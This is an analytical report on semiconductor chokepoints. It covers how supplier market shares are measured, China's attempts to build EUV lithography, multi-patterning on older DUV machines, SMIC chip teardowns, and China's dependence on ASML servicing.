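A country's share depends on whether researchers count companies or factories. By headquarters, American firms had 33 percent of fabrication in the CSET map and Chinese firms had 7 percent. By location, Khan puts 10 percent of world fab capacity in the United States and 20 percent in China, though foreign companies own more than 40 percent of the Chinese capacity. Location is the better measure for assessing earthquake risk. Headquarters is usually the better starting point for export restrictions because governments can give orders to companies based in their territory, though this measure gives little information about who controls a foreign subsidiary.

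How a study classifies Mattson Technology can change the market shares it reports for the United States and China. Mattson is based in the United States, but the Chinese investor Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which uses an older edition of the CSET data, counts Mattson among the American firms that sell 90 percent of rapid thermal processing tools, which heat wafers in short bursts. CSET's 2025 analysis counts it as Chinese, and it is the main reason that China ties with Japan for first place in dry stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist. Anyone who compared the two editions directly could mistake Mattson's reclassification for progress by China's toolmakers.

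EDA software has a similar problem. According to CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, one of the three largest suppliers, Mentor Graphics, is an American subsidiary of the German company Siemens. Khan gives Mentor 15 percent of the market, so CSET's figure of 96 percent for the American share must include it. Counting Mentor as German would lower the American share to about 81 percent.

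How broadly a study defines each product class matters at least as much. Varadarajan and colleagues combine EDA software with licensed chip designs and give American firms 68 percent of the total, just above the 65 percent threshold used in the earlier count. The CSET map separates the two and shows American firms with a near monopoly in software (96 percent) but only an ordinary lead in designs (52 percent).

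The broad category of deposition tools also hides concentration in narrower classes. American firms had 61 percent of the category in 2024, which is below the 65 percent threshold for a concentrated point. But they had 78 percent of tools for chemical vapour deposition, which grows films from gases, and 86 percent of tools for physical vapour deposition, which is mostly used for metals. Both would count even under the stricter threshold in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, the online version of CSET's map. It uses its darkest shading only for products where one country has more than 75 percent. Narrow classes can also make a country's lead look more important than it is. China jointly leads in dry stripping tools, but that market is worth about $300 million, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching tools.

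Even a narrow class of inputs can hide a sole supplier further upstream. In 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Japan disrupted 60 percent of the world's supply of epoxy resin for chips. Varas and colleagues report that US memory chip prices rose from about $30 to $80 a megabyte. Looking only at the Dutch monopoly on EUV machines likewise misses the German and American suppliers of critical parts. The market-share data also leave out skilled labour, which the October 2022 rules restricted too by barring Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China. Hundreds of engineers from American companies then left their posts at Chinese chipmakers, according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*.

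A high market share does not prove that no one else could make the product. Japanese firms have 88 percent of the market for machines that handle wafers, but Lin notes that the technology is relatively simple and that five other countries, including China, already make these machines. Such a share may only mean that nobody has had a reason to compete. A company with a small share can also have advanced technology. The Chinese company AMEC has about 5 percent of the dry etching market, but it supplied etching tools for the 7 and 5 nm lines of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, though not for the finest features.

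World market share can also understate how far China has replaced imports at home. Chinese firms held 7 percent of the world market for deposition tools and 11 percent for dry etching tools in 2024. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the domestic share of China's market for all types of equipment at 23.2 percent in 2025, up from 8 percent in 2021. This share is more relevant to a restriction on sales to China, but an average across all tools does not show whether a fab can do without any particular one.

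### Who supplies what

The table gives shares of world sales by where suppliers are headquartered. The 2024 figures come from CSET, which uses revenue that companies report to the research firm TechInsights and warns that market share lags behind innovation. These figures omit tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use, so they could miss a Chinese machine used only in its maker's own fab. Rows marked 2019–21 come from Lin, who dates the data to about 2021, though most of that edition dates from 2019 according to the Explorer's change log. The 2019 rows come from Khan and colleagues, who name the supplier countries for photoresist but don't give their shares.

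| Input | Leading suppliers | Share by country | China's share | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands 100% | None | 2019–21 |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands 91%, Japan 9% | None | 2019–21 |
| All lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | Negligible | 2024 |
| Tools that coat and develop advanced photoresist | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Japan 96% | Less advanced models only | 2019–21 |
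| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States 59%, Japan 29% | 11% | 2024 |
| All deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | 7% | 2024 |
| Atomic layer deposition | Not given | Not given | Under 1% | 2024 |
| CMP | Applied Materials, Hwatsing | United States 60% | Almost 11% (2023) | 2024 |
| Dry stripping | Mattson, Kokusai | China 35%, Japan 35% | 35% | 2024 |
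| Advanced photomasks | Not given | Japan 53%, United States 40%, Taiwan 7% | None | 2019–21 |
| EUV and immersion photoresist | Not given | Japan, United States, South Korea | Not given | 2021 |
| Silicon wafers | Not given | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16%, Europe 14% | 4% | 2019 |
| EDA software | Synopsys, Cadence, Mentor Graphics | United States 96% | Under 1% | 2019 |
| Licensed chip designs | Arm, Synopsys | United States 52%, Europe 43% | 2% | 2019 |

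## Whether China can replace extreme ultraviolet lithography

EUV lithography is the strongest candidate for a chokepoint on any of these lists. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, has never sold one to a customer in China. China is trying to build its own, and a prototype in Shenzhen already produces EUV light. But a fab needs much more than light from such a machine, and estimates of how long ASML's monopoly will last differ mainly because people disagree about how hard the rest is.

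### How the machine works

An EUV machine has to make its own light, because no lamp or ordinary laser is bright enough at 13.5 nm. A generator shoots 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across, through a vacuum vessel. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet and turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons. At about 200,000°C the plasma gives off EUV light. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) names the main suppliers of the light source as Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Trumpf, a German laser maker. The Dutch company VDL supplies the vessel.

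Only a small part of the laser's energy becomes usable light. *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source* (Mizoguchi, 2025) reports that the Japanese company Gigaphoton's source reached 330 W of EUV light using a laser with an average output of about 30,000 W. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 W. Photoresist needs a certain dose of light, so a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. An exposure that takes ten seconds at 600 W would take almost seven minutes at 15 W. The source also has to run with very little downtime and without releasing so much tin that it spoils the nearest mirror.

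Air and lenses both absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel between mirrors in a vacuum. The German optics company Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be less than a millimetre high, according to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). At the same ratio, the largest bump on a mirror half a metre across would be less than about 0.6 nm high, the width of a few atoms.

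Even these mirrors waste most of the light. The technology site TechPowerUp puts the loss at 40 percent per mirror and the share that reaches the wafer at 1 percent. These figures imply about nine reflections, since 0.6 to the ninth power is 0.01. A 600 W source would therefore deliver about 6 W to the wafer. If a country's mirrors each lost 50 percent instead, only 0.2 percent of the light would get through, and it would need a source about five times as powerful as ASML's to deliver the same amount of light.

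The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern made of a material that absorbs the light. The Japanese companies AGC and Hoya make the blank masks, which have to be almost free of defects because any flaw can repeat on every die. During an exposure, the mask and the wafer move in step on separate stages, and each layer has to line up with the one below. ASML's best immersion machines keep the alignment error to 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). An EUV machine prints finer lines, so it should need to be at least as accurate. VDL and Berliner Glas, a German company that ASML owns, supply the wafer-handling equipment.

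ASML reportedly makes only 15 percent of an EUV machine itself. About 5,000 suppliers provide the 100,000 parts. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* explains that ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. Zeiss makes its EUV optics in a subsidiary that works exclusively with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it.

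### How ASML became the only supplier

American researchers began trying to form images with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, then known as soft X-rays, in 1981. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT showed an early result in 1986 to an audience that did not seem to believe it. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, 38 years after the research began.

Governments paid for much of the early work on EUV, and chipmakers paid for much of the rest. In 1992 Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research. When the US Department of Energy stopped funding a national programme a few years later, Intel led a consortium called EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to three national laboratories in 1997. Japan and the European Commission funded their own programmes. By 2012 ASML was short of cash just as customers were testing its first machines, and Intel,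 Samsung and TSMC together agreed to put in $6 billion in exchange for shares.

ASML shipped its first two EUV prototypes in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. The New York centre made the world's first EUV test chips in 2008. Samsung received a preproduction machine in 2010, and ASML shipped its first production model in 2013, but chipmakers needed another six years to get products to market. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, but according to VerWey, ASML only assigned a small team to build one that year, and the team took five more years to finish.

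Canon and Nikon led world lithography sales in the mid-1990s, but Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon did in 2011. Canon had first backed a form of X-ray lithography, and Nikon had backed electron beams. The US government would not let the EUV LLC consortium license its technology to Japanese toolmakers, while ASML joined the consortium in 1999. Costs also rose, from the $15–20 million a machine that ASML and Nikon quoted in 2001 to $120 million for ASML's 2010 model.

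Gigaphoton carried on without them. Its light source reached 330 W with the help of government matching funds, but the company had nobody to sell to, because ASML had bought its competitor Cymer in 2013 and no Japanese company was making EUV machines any more. It closed the site in 2022 and gave the laser to Kyushu University. Japan's experience suggests that developing a good light source is not most of the work of producing an EUV machine. It is weaker evidence about China's chances, because the Japanese companies quit for lack of customers and money, and the Chinese government can supply both.

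### What China has built so far

Reports of Chinese progress often fail to distinguish between producing EUV light, printing a pattern on a wafer with it, and making chips in volume. China has produced EUV light, but there is no confirmed case of it printing a pattern on a wafer. The New York centre did so within about two years of receiving ASML's prototype.

Reuters published the most detailed account of China's EUV prototype in December 2025, relying on anonymous sources. It reported that a team of former ASML engineers completed the machine in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor because the team failed to match the size of ASML's machine and made its own many times larger to get more power. It generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip at the time of the report. The government wants working chips from it by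 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Both dates are for chips from a prototype, not volume production.

The project depends heavily on foreign knowledge and parts. The sources thought copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without ASML veterans. Recruits worked under false names. Intermediary companies bought second-hand components, some of them from ASML's suppliers, and the team salvaged others from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts from lithography machines while a camera films each desk. The sources said the prototype lags mainly because the team has struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss. A research institute in Changchun supplied substitute optics that were good enough to get the machine running but still need a lot of work.

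China has the same problem with lenses for older machines. Its flagship immersion DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Little evidence has emerged since then that the prototype has started printing. In July 2026 Reuters still described it as years from production, and Tom's Hardware reported in August that it had yet to expose a wafer. Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, has since confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His confirmation makes the programme's existence harder to doubt but doesn't show how well the machine works.

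More is known about Chinese light sources, and the published figures are well short of ASML's:

| Source | EUV power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASML production machines | About 600 W | In use in fabs |
| Gigaphoton, Japan | 330 W | Closed in 2022 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | About 100 W | Laboratory |
| Langdao Silex, Shanghai | Over 15 W | Prototype, October 2026 |

Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots at Tsinghua University, claims that 90 percent of the components in its EUV light source are domestic and expects to commercialise it in three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, identifies power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. The domestic share may matter more to China than the power, since a source made from salvaged parts cannot go into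 production. Even so, Langdao's source has less than a twentieth of the power that Gigaphoton reached before it gave up.

The Harbin team heats the tin with an electrical discharge, assisted by a laser. This is simpler and cheaper than ASML's method, but TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* argues that the savings apply to inspection tools and disappear in lithography, where fabs need far more power. The Japanese company Ushio also developed a discharge source for lithography, but switched to mask inspection in about 2013 and found a buyer there. Another Chinese team, led by ASML's former head of light source technology, Lin Nan, uses a solid-state laser and converts 3.42 percent of its energy into EUV light. Tom's Hardware puts the level needed for commercial use at about 5.5 percent, so Lin's laser would have to be 1.6 times as powerful to produce as much light as one that reached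 that level.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that some of these announcements are meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Ahn points out that the South Korean company Esol could also claim to have made an EUV source and printed a pattern, and that this would mean little for commercial production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* likewise advises caution after years of false rumours about Chinese lithography. In March 2025 Chinese media carried claims, never confirmed by a primary source, that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026.

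### Other ways to make the light, or do without it

A particle accelerator can also produce EUV light by forcing fast electrons to change direction. The most developed Chinese effort is Tsinghua University's steady-state microbunching project, which would store electrons in a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference and pack them into very short bunches so that their light adds up. The project has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing, but in 2026 it was still academic research.

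The American company xLight is further along with a free-electron laser, which makes light by sending electrons down a line of magnets. It expects to have a prototype running in 2028, according to Chanelink. xLight's slides show one accelerator supplying light to two fabs, and chart future sources, including ASML's, at 1,000 to 3,000 W. But xLight wants to supply its light to ASML's machines, so its success would strengthen ASML's position. Inversion Semiconductor, by contrast, aims to compete with ASML using an accelerator and X-rays, DIGITIMES reported in August 2026. It is still developing its platform.

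A particle accelerator could replace the tin source and its lasers. China would still need the mirrors, masks and stages, and the Shenzhen team has had the most trouble with optics.

A design from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan would lose much less light because its projection system has only two mirrors. At a loss of 40 percent per mirror, each mirror removed raises the light at the wafer by two thirds. OIST (2024) estimates that the design would need a source of just 20 W, which is not much stronger than Langdao's. The design had yet to be demonstrated in experiments when OIST announced it, and its two mirrors would still have to meet the usual standard.

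Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into a soft film instead of using EUV light. Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine for advanced chips in 2023. Because the stamp touches the wafer, dirt and wear can cause defects. Lining up one layer with the next is also difficult. The method has not yet replaced EUV in the volume production of advanced processors. Canon is Japanese, so if China bought its machines, it would still depend on one of the countries that already restrict chipmaking tools.

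### Necessity and concentration

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine, as the American think tank AEI notes. It used multi-patterning on older immersion machines. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with the older technology, so at that node EUV mainly saves time and money. The older method becomes steadily less practical at later nodes, and AI Futures Project concludes that China cannot effectively pursue anything below 7 nm without EUV. TSMC is already producing at 2 nm. Chinese chip executives seem to agree that EUV machines matter, as they name EUV lithography as a particular target of American efforts to contain their industry in a February 2026 article summarised by TrendForce.

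The supply of EUV machines is as concentrated as any in chipmaking, because ASML has no competitor and some of its suppliers have no real equal. Chinese fabs also have no EUV machines to run, repair or copy. Components still reach China, however. Auctions there were selling older ASML lithography equipment as late as October 2025, and the Shenzhen prototype reportedly contains restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Second-hand parts can keep a research project going, but they can't serve as the supply chain for a production line.

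### How long a replacement would take

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most careful public estimate of when China could produce chips in volume with its own extreme ultraviolet machines. The group takes the time ASML and its partners needed to get from a given stage to volume production of 5 nm chips in 2020, then adds it to the date when China reached a similar stage.

| Starting point for ASML and its partners | Years to 2020 | Comparable point in China | Result |
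|---|---|---|---|
| EUV LLC forms, 1997 | 23 | State industrial plan names EUV as a goal, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV LLC forms, 1997 | 23 | Huawei takes a central role, 2021 | 2044 |
| Demonstration machine, 2008 | 12 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| Demonstration machine, 2006 | 14 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The 2044 date is the hardest to defend. ASML's first prototypes came nine years after EUV LLC formed. If China's serious effort began in 2021, it had a prototype in four years, and the 2044 date is right only if it now slows down enough to take 23 years in total. But salvaged parts are most useful at the prototype stage, so a quick start may be a poor guide to the pace of later work.

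ASML's technology took 11 years to get from the first test chips in 2008 to products in 2019. If the Shenzhen machine meets China's targets and makes its first chips between 2028 and 2030, the same interval would put products in 2039–2041. At twice ASML's pace, they would follow in the mid-2030s. The government's targets for first chips are therefore compatible with the sceptics' forecasts for products.

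China has several reasons to expect to develop EUV lithography faster than ASML did. It knows that the design works and can skip dead ends, such as the xenon that ASML tried before tin. It has recruited people who have already solved the problems once, and hackers have repeatedly broken into ASML. Its state funds do not need to make a profit. ASML's development time also included years when EUV was less urgent, because engineers in the early 2000s kept finding ways to extend DUV lithography. Chinese chipmakers have more reason to hurry because they cannot buy EUV machines at all.

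China could also take longer than ASML did for other reasons. ASML's suppliers were world leaders before they began working on EUV, while many of China's grew out of university projects. Chinese firms have barely started on EUV photoresist and have less than 1 percent of the market even for older DUV photoresists. ASML also learned by working closely with TSMC, Samsung and Intel on real wafers. SMIC has less experience at advanced nodes, and Chinese fabs have mostly avoided domestic lithography machines. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs". SMIC has since begun testing a domestic immersion machine, so their reluctance may be fading.

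A more basic weakness of the method is that only ASML has brought a commercial EUV machine to market. Canon and Nikon never did, despite decades of experience in lithography, so an average completion time for all three attempts can't be calculated. How much their failures should lengthen the estimate depends on whether money or engineering stopped them. For Nikon at least, the history suggests it was mainly money.

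Most other forecasts fall in the same range. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that analysts at the Swiss bank UBS think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade and place it about where ASML was in 2004. ASML needed roughly 15 more years to produce commercial machines, and the same pace would put China at about 2041. Industry observers in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) find a laboratory demonstration plausible but mass production before 2030 highly unlikely. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and predicts "pre-commercial" machines by 2030, a description that fitted ASML's machines from 2006 to 2019.

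ASML's history is least useful for judging how AI might affect the estimate. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and AI Futures Project thinks coding agents could already help write them. More capable systems might replace some experiments with simulations or learn more from each experiment, but engineers would still have to test materials and expose wafers. AI could shorten the estimated timeline, but nobody can yet calculate by how much, and the group treats this as a large source of uncertainty.

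The evidence makes volume production with Chinese EUV machines very unlikely before 2030 and most likely between the mid-2030s and the early 2040s. A first exposed wafer from Shenzhen would be stronger evidence than another announcement about light sources. China would then need many machines. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese chipmakers could want more than 100 a year, and ASML has already shipped hundreds. ASML is also delivering its next model to TSMC and Intel for trials, and Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts its price at $350 million.

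## How far older immersion machines get round the EUV ban

China is unlikely to make chips in volume with its own EUV machines before the mid-2030s. Until then, the effect of the EUV ban depends on how much Chinese fabs can do with immersion DUV machines, which they already own in large numbers. An immersion machine can print lines at a pitch of about 72 nm at best in a single exposure, but SMIC uses multi-patterning to make wires with a pitch as small as 32.5 nm on its newest chips.

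### How multi-patterning works

The simplest version splits a dense pattern between two masks. The fab prints every other line, etches those lines into a hard film, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Each exposure then only has to print lines at twice the final pitch, but the second set has to land exactly halfway between the lines of the first. The NXT:1980Fi, an immersion model that ASML ships to China, has an alignment error of 2.5 nm. In a pattern of 20 nm lines with 20 nm gaps, a miss of that size would make the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm.

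For the densest layers, fabs avoid much of this problem with self-aligned double patterning:

1. The fab prints lines at twice the final pitch and etches them into a temporary film. These temporary lines are called mandrels.
2. A deposition machine covers the mandrels with a thin, even coating.
3. An etching machine removes the coating from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of the mandrels, as thin walls called spacers.
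4. The fab removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so there are now twice as many lines.
5. The fab etches the spacer pattern into the layer below.
6. One or more further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs them to end.

The mandrels and the thickness of the coating set the spacing, so no second exposure has to land between the lines. Alignment still matters for the cuts, because a misplaced cut can sever the wrong wire.

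Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second set. Mandrels with a pitch of 128 nm produce spacers at 64 nm and then at 32 nm. Starting from 72 nm, double patterning can reach a pitch of about 36 nm and quadruple patterning about 18 nm. TSMC's 5 nm process has a minimum metal pitch of 28 nm, and SemiAnalysis thinks a fab could make it without EUV. Resolution alone therefore does not prevent immersion machines from making chips more advanced than 7 nm.

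The added steps are expensive, though, and SemiAnalysis says quadruple patterning is generally as far as a fab can economically stretch DUV. ASML counts 34 lithography steps at 7 nm without EUV and nine with it. *The Lithography Loophole*, an AEI paper (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), estimates that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each wafer also spends longer in the fab, so engineers wait longer to learn whether a process change worked.

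Multi-patterning lowers yield most at a fab that is still learning to control each step. If each lithography step, with its deposition and etching, ruins one die in 200, nine steps leave 96 percent of dies working and 34 steps leave 84 percent. If each step ruins one die in 50, nine steps leave 83 percent working and 34 steps leave 50 percent.

### What teardowns show about SMIC's chips

A teardown laboratory slices a finished chip and measures it under an electron microscope. The spacing of the lines indicates how the fab must have made them. SMIC has shipped three generations of 7 nm process, all without EUV:

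- N+1 was in chips on sale by 2022.
- N+2 appeared in late 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, Huawei's first flagship phone processor since it lost access to TSMC in 2020. heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats the view that N+2 closely copies TSMC's original 7 nm process.
- N+3 followed in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030.

Measurements don't support calling SMIC's N+3 process "5 nm-class", although some observers expected a 5 nm process and people still use the label. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that its features are significantly larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a report from SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory, calculates a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. That is 5 percent higher than TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm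 process that uses some EUV, and about 18 percent lower than TSMC's 5 nm process.

SMIC had to use more aggressive patterning than TSMC to reach that density:

| Feature | Pitch on SMIC N+3 | Pitch on TSMC N6 | Patterning on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | About 32 nm | 34 nm | Quadruple |
| Lowest metal layer (M0) | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm | Quadruple |
| Next metal layer (M1) | 38 nm | 57 nm | Double |
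| Next metal layer (M2) | 40 nm | About 40 nm | Double |

The 38 nm layer is close to the 36 nm limit of double patterning. None of the metal layers the laboratory compared needs quadruple patterning on N6.

Comparing processes by a single pitch can be misleading. N+3 has a layer with a 32.5 nm pitch, which is finer than the 36 nm layer on Intel's much more advanced 18A process, as Intel currently ships it. Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, which left room to space the wires on the front further apart. STEEL Team and colleagues make this comparison and call it cherry-picked.

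In use, phones with the Kirin 9030 perform about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 W, compared with 4.5 W for Huawei's. Huawei's core designs account for part of that gap and SMIC's process for the rest.

### Yield and cost

A teardown cannot measure yield, because the laboratory only sees chips that worked. The most widely repeated estimates are that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and has a yield as low as 20 percent. Fedasiuk and Torres take both from a trade-press report of March 2025, months before N+3 chips reached customers, so both are forecasts for a process that was still in development. An investor's newsletter, *China DUV Risks For ASML* by helioscapitalpartner, puts yields at around 50 percent for advanced Chinese chips made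 with multi-patterning. Both yield figures mean little because neither comes with a die size.

It is also unclear whether SMIC's 40 to 50 percent cost premium already accounts for yield. If it does, a working SMIC chip costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's. If the premium is per wafer, and 80 percent of TSMC's dies work compared with 20 percent of SMIC's, a working SMIC chip costs about six times as much.

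Die size matters most for AI processors. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm². Suppose an AI die measures 700 mm², five times as much, and defects fall at random. Its yield is then the phone chip's yield to the fifth power:

| Yield on a 140 mm² phone chip | Yield on a 700 mm² AI die |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 72% | 20% |
| 50% | 3% |

Real yields should be somewhat better, because defects cluster and designers can include spare cores to replace broken ones. Even so, defects are the reason TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts N+3 as production-quality for phones but expects low yields on data-centre chips. Huawei could keep making its AI dies on the older N+2 process, which SMIC has had more time to improve.

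SMIC has some room left to shrink its chips. STEEL Team and colleagues describe a hypothetical N+4 process that would match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. It would probably need quadruple patterning on two more metal layers, and they expect it to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3. Beyond that, SMIC could move power wiring to the back of the chip, and Huawei plans to stack layers of logic. So immersion machines have no sharp cut-off at 7 nm, but each further gain in density costs more than the one before, and TSMC keeps advancing in the meantime.

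### How many machines Huawei's target would need

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese firms bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024, applying a 70 percent Chinese share to the 129 that ASML shipped that year. Running day and night at 275 wafers an hour, each machine could make 2.4 million passes a year, with each pass exposing one wafer once. They conclude that China's machines can almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei was aiming for in 2026.

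Their conclusion can be checked with a short formula:

machines needed = (dies wanted × passes per wafer) / (dies per wafer × yield × passes per machine per year)

By one estimate, a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each. If the 80 steps include each of those layers only once, the total is between 92 and 116 passes per wafer. But fabs can print the coarser layers on older machines without immersion, so even 80 immersion passes may be too many.

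The size of Huawei's AI dies is the weakest input. The 140 mm² of the Kirin 9030 is a measurement, and the 700 mm² used for an AI die is an assumption. After losses at the wafer's edge, a 300 mm wafer holds about 448 dies of the first size and 75 of the second. With 75 dies per wafer, 20 percent yield and 80 passes, the formula gives

(1,600,000 × 80) / (75 × 0.20 × 2,400,000) = 3.6 machines

No machine runs all year at full speed, so the later rows of the next table assume half as many passes. They also cover lower yields and more exposures.

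| Die area | Yield | Passes per wafer | Passes per machine per year | Wafers needed per year | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mm² | 50% | 80 | 2.4 million | 7,000 | 0.2 |
| 700 mm² | 20% | 80 | 2.4 million | 107,000 | 3.6 |
| 700 mm² | 20% | 80 | 1.2 million | 107,000 | 7 |
| 700 mm² | 5% | 80 | 1.2 million | 427,000 | 28 |
| 700 mm² | 5% | 116 | 1.2 million | 427,000 | 41 |

Even the harshest case requires less than half of the machines bought in one year. With 116 passes and machines running at half speed, yield would have to fall to about 2 percent before all 90 machines were needed to meet the target. The fab would then have to start about 78,000 wafers a month, and its etching, deposition and inspection tools would also have to keep up.

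But most of the 90 machines are probably not making AI processors. Memory makers such as CXMT also use immersion machines, as do the many fabs that make 28 nm and similar chips for cars and appliances. If only one in ten of the machines bought in 2024 makes advanced logic, those nine would be enough at 20 percent yield but far too few at 5 percent. Machines bought in other years add to the supply, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China has several hundred in total.

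The size of that fleet is uncertain. AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines imported from 2021 to 2024, which is hard to reconcile with 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone unless buying surged that year. A surge is plausible because the Dutch government took over licensing of two widely used models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, on 7 September 2024, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. TechPowerUp quotes ASML's China president as saying that about 1,400 of the company's machines were in the country. That figure, from around late 2023, includes measuring tools and lithography machines without immersion.

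The number of immersion machines therefore probably did not limit Huawei's 2026 target. Yield, the supply of other tools and the supply of high-bandwidth memory are more likely limits. But making fifty times as many dies would occupy about 355 machines running at half speed with a 20 percent yield, which could be more than China has.

Fedasiuk and Torres go further and estimate that the 90 machines could support "several million" 7 nm wafers a year. At 80 immersion passes per wafer, the machines could process at most 2.7 million wafers a year, or 1.35 million at half speed. Reaching their figure would require the machines to run almost perfectly, or each wafer to need far fewer than 80 passes.

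STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to a rival, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. Hua Hong's machines may therefore also be available for making advanced chips, and a restriction aimed only at SMIC's fabs would miss them.

### Why an installed machine still depends on ASML

Chinese fabs still depend on ASML after they buy its immersion machines. An immersion machine has to place each exposure within a few nanometres while handling hundreds of wafers an hour, but its moving parts wear, its sensors drift and its laser needs new components. Fedasiuk and Torres report that the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML's engineers often carry out in China.

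Chipmakers also depend on the machine's software, which corrects small errors in alignment and focus. Some of its settings are useful mainly for multi-patterning, and in December 2024 the United States restricted software that would unlock such settings on DUV machines.

Nobody has published a test of how long the machines would run without ASML. The shortest estimate is in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, which warned that advanced machines might become inoperable the following year if the ban went ahead. That fits a six-month maintenance interval, but it is a journalist's warning unsupported by measurement.

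Other evidence suggests that the hardware is durable. Powers (2023), writing for ASML, reports that about 1,800 PAS 5500 machines, 95 percent of the series, are still in use. ASML was selling that series in the 1990s. But the company refurbishes 20 to 25 of these machines in a typical year, so the figure shows how long they can last with the manufacturer's help.

Chinese fabs have been upgrading older ASML machines with parts and engineers from third parties. Tom's Hardware notes that many components are designed to be replaceable. Regulators also have difficulty telling a repair from an upgrade. If outside engineers can improve a machine, they can presumably keep it running for a while.

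Fabs could also take parts from idle machines. If Huawei's dies need only 7 to 41 machines out of several hundred, the government could strip many of the others for parts to keep those running, but it would lose the chips that the stripped machines now make. This would work less well for parts that wear out at the same rate in every machine.

Without ASML's support, a fab's immersion machines would probably become less precise before they stopped working. An alignment error of 5 nm might be tolerable for many older chips but would ruin a dense layer of a 7 nm chip. A reasonable guess is that advanced production would begin to suffer within a year but might continue at lower yields for several years, while older chips would be less affected.

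Peter Wennink, then ASML's outgoing chief executive, expected a ban on servicing some high-end machines to affect only a few Chinese fabs and to have no significant impact on ASML's finances (Tom's Hardware, *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*). Such a ban could still seriously harm China, because those few fabs would include the ones that make its most advanced chips. Proposals in Washington to ban servicing target these advanced fabs.

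### China's own immersion machines

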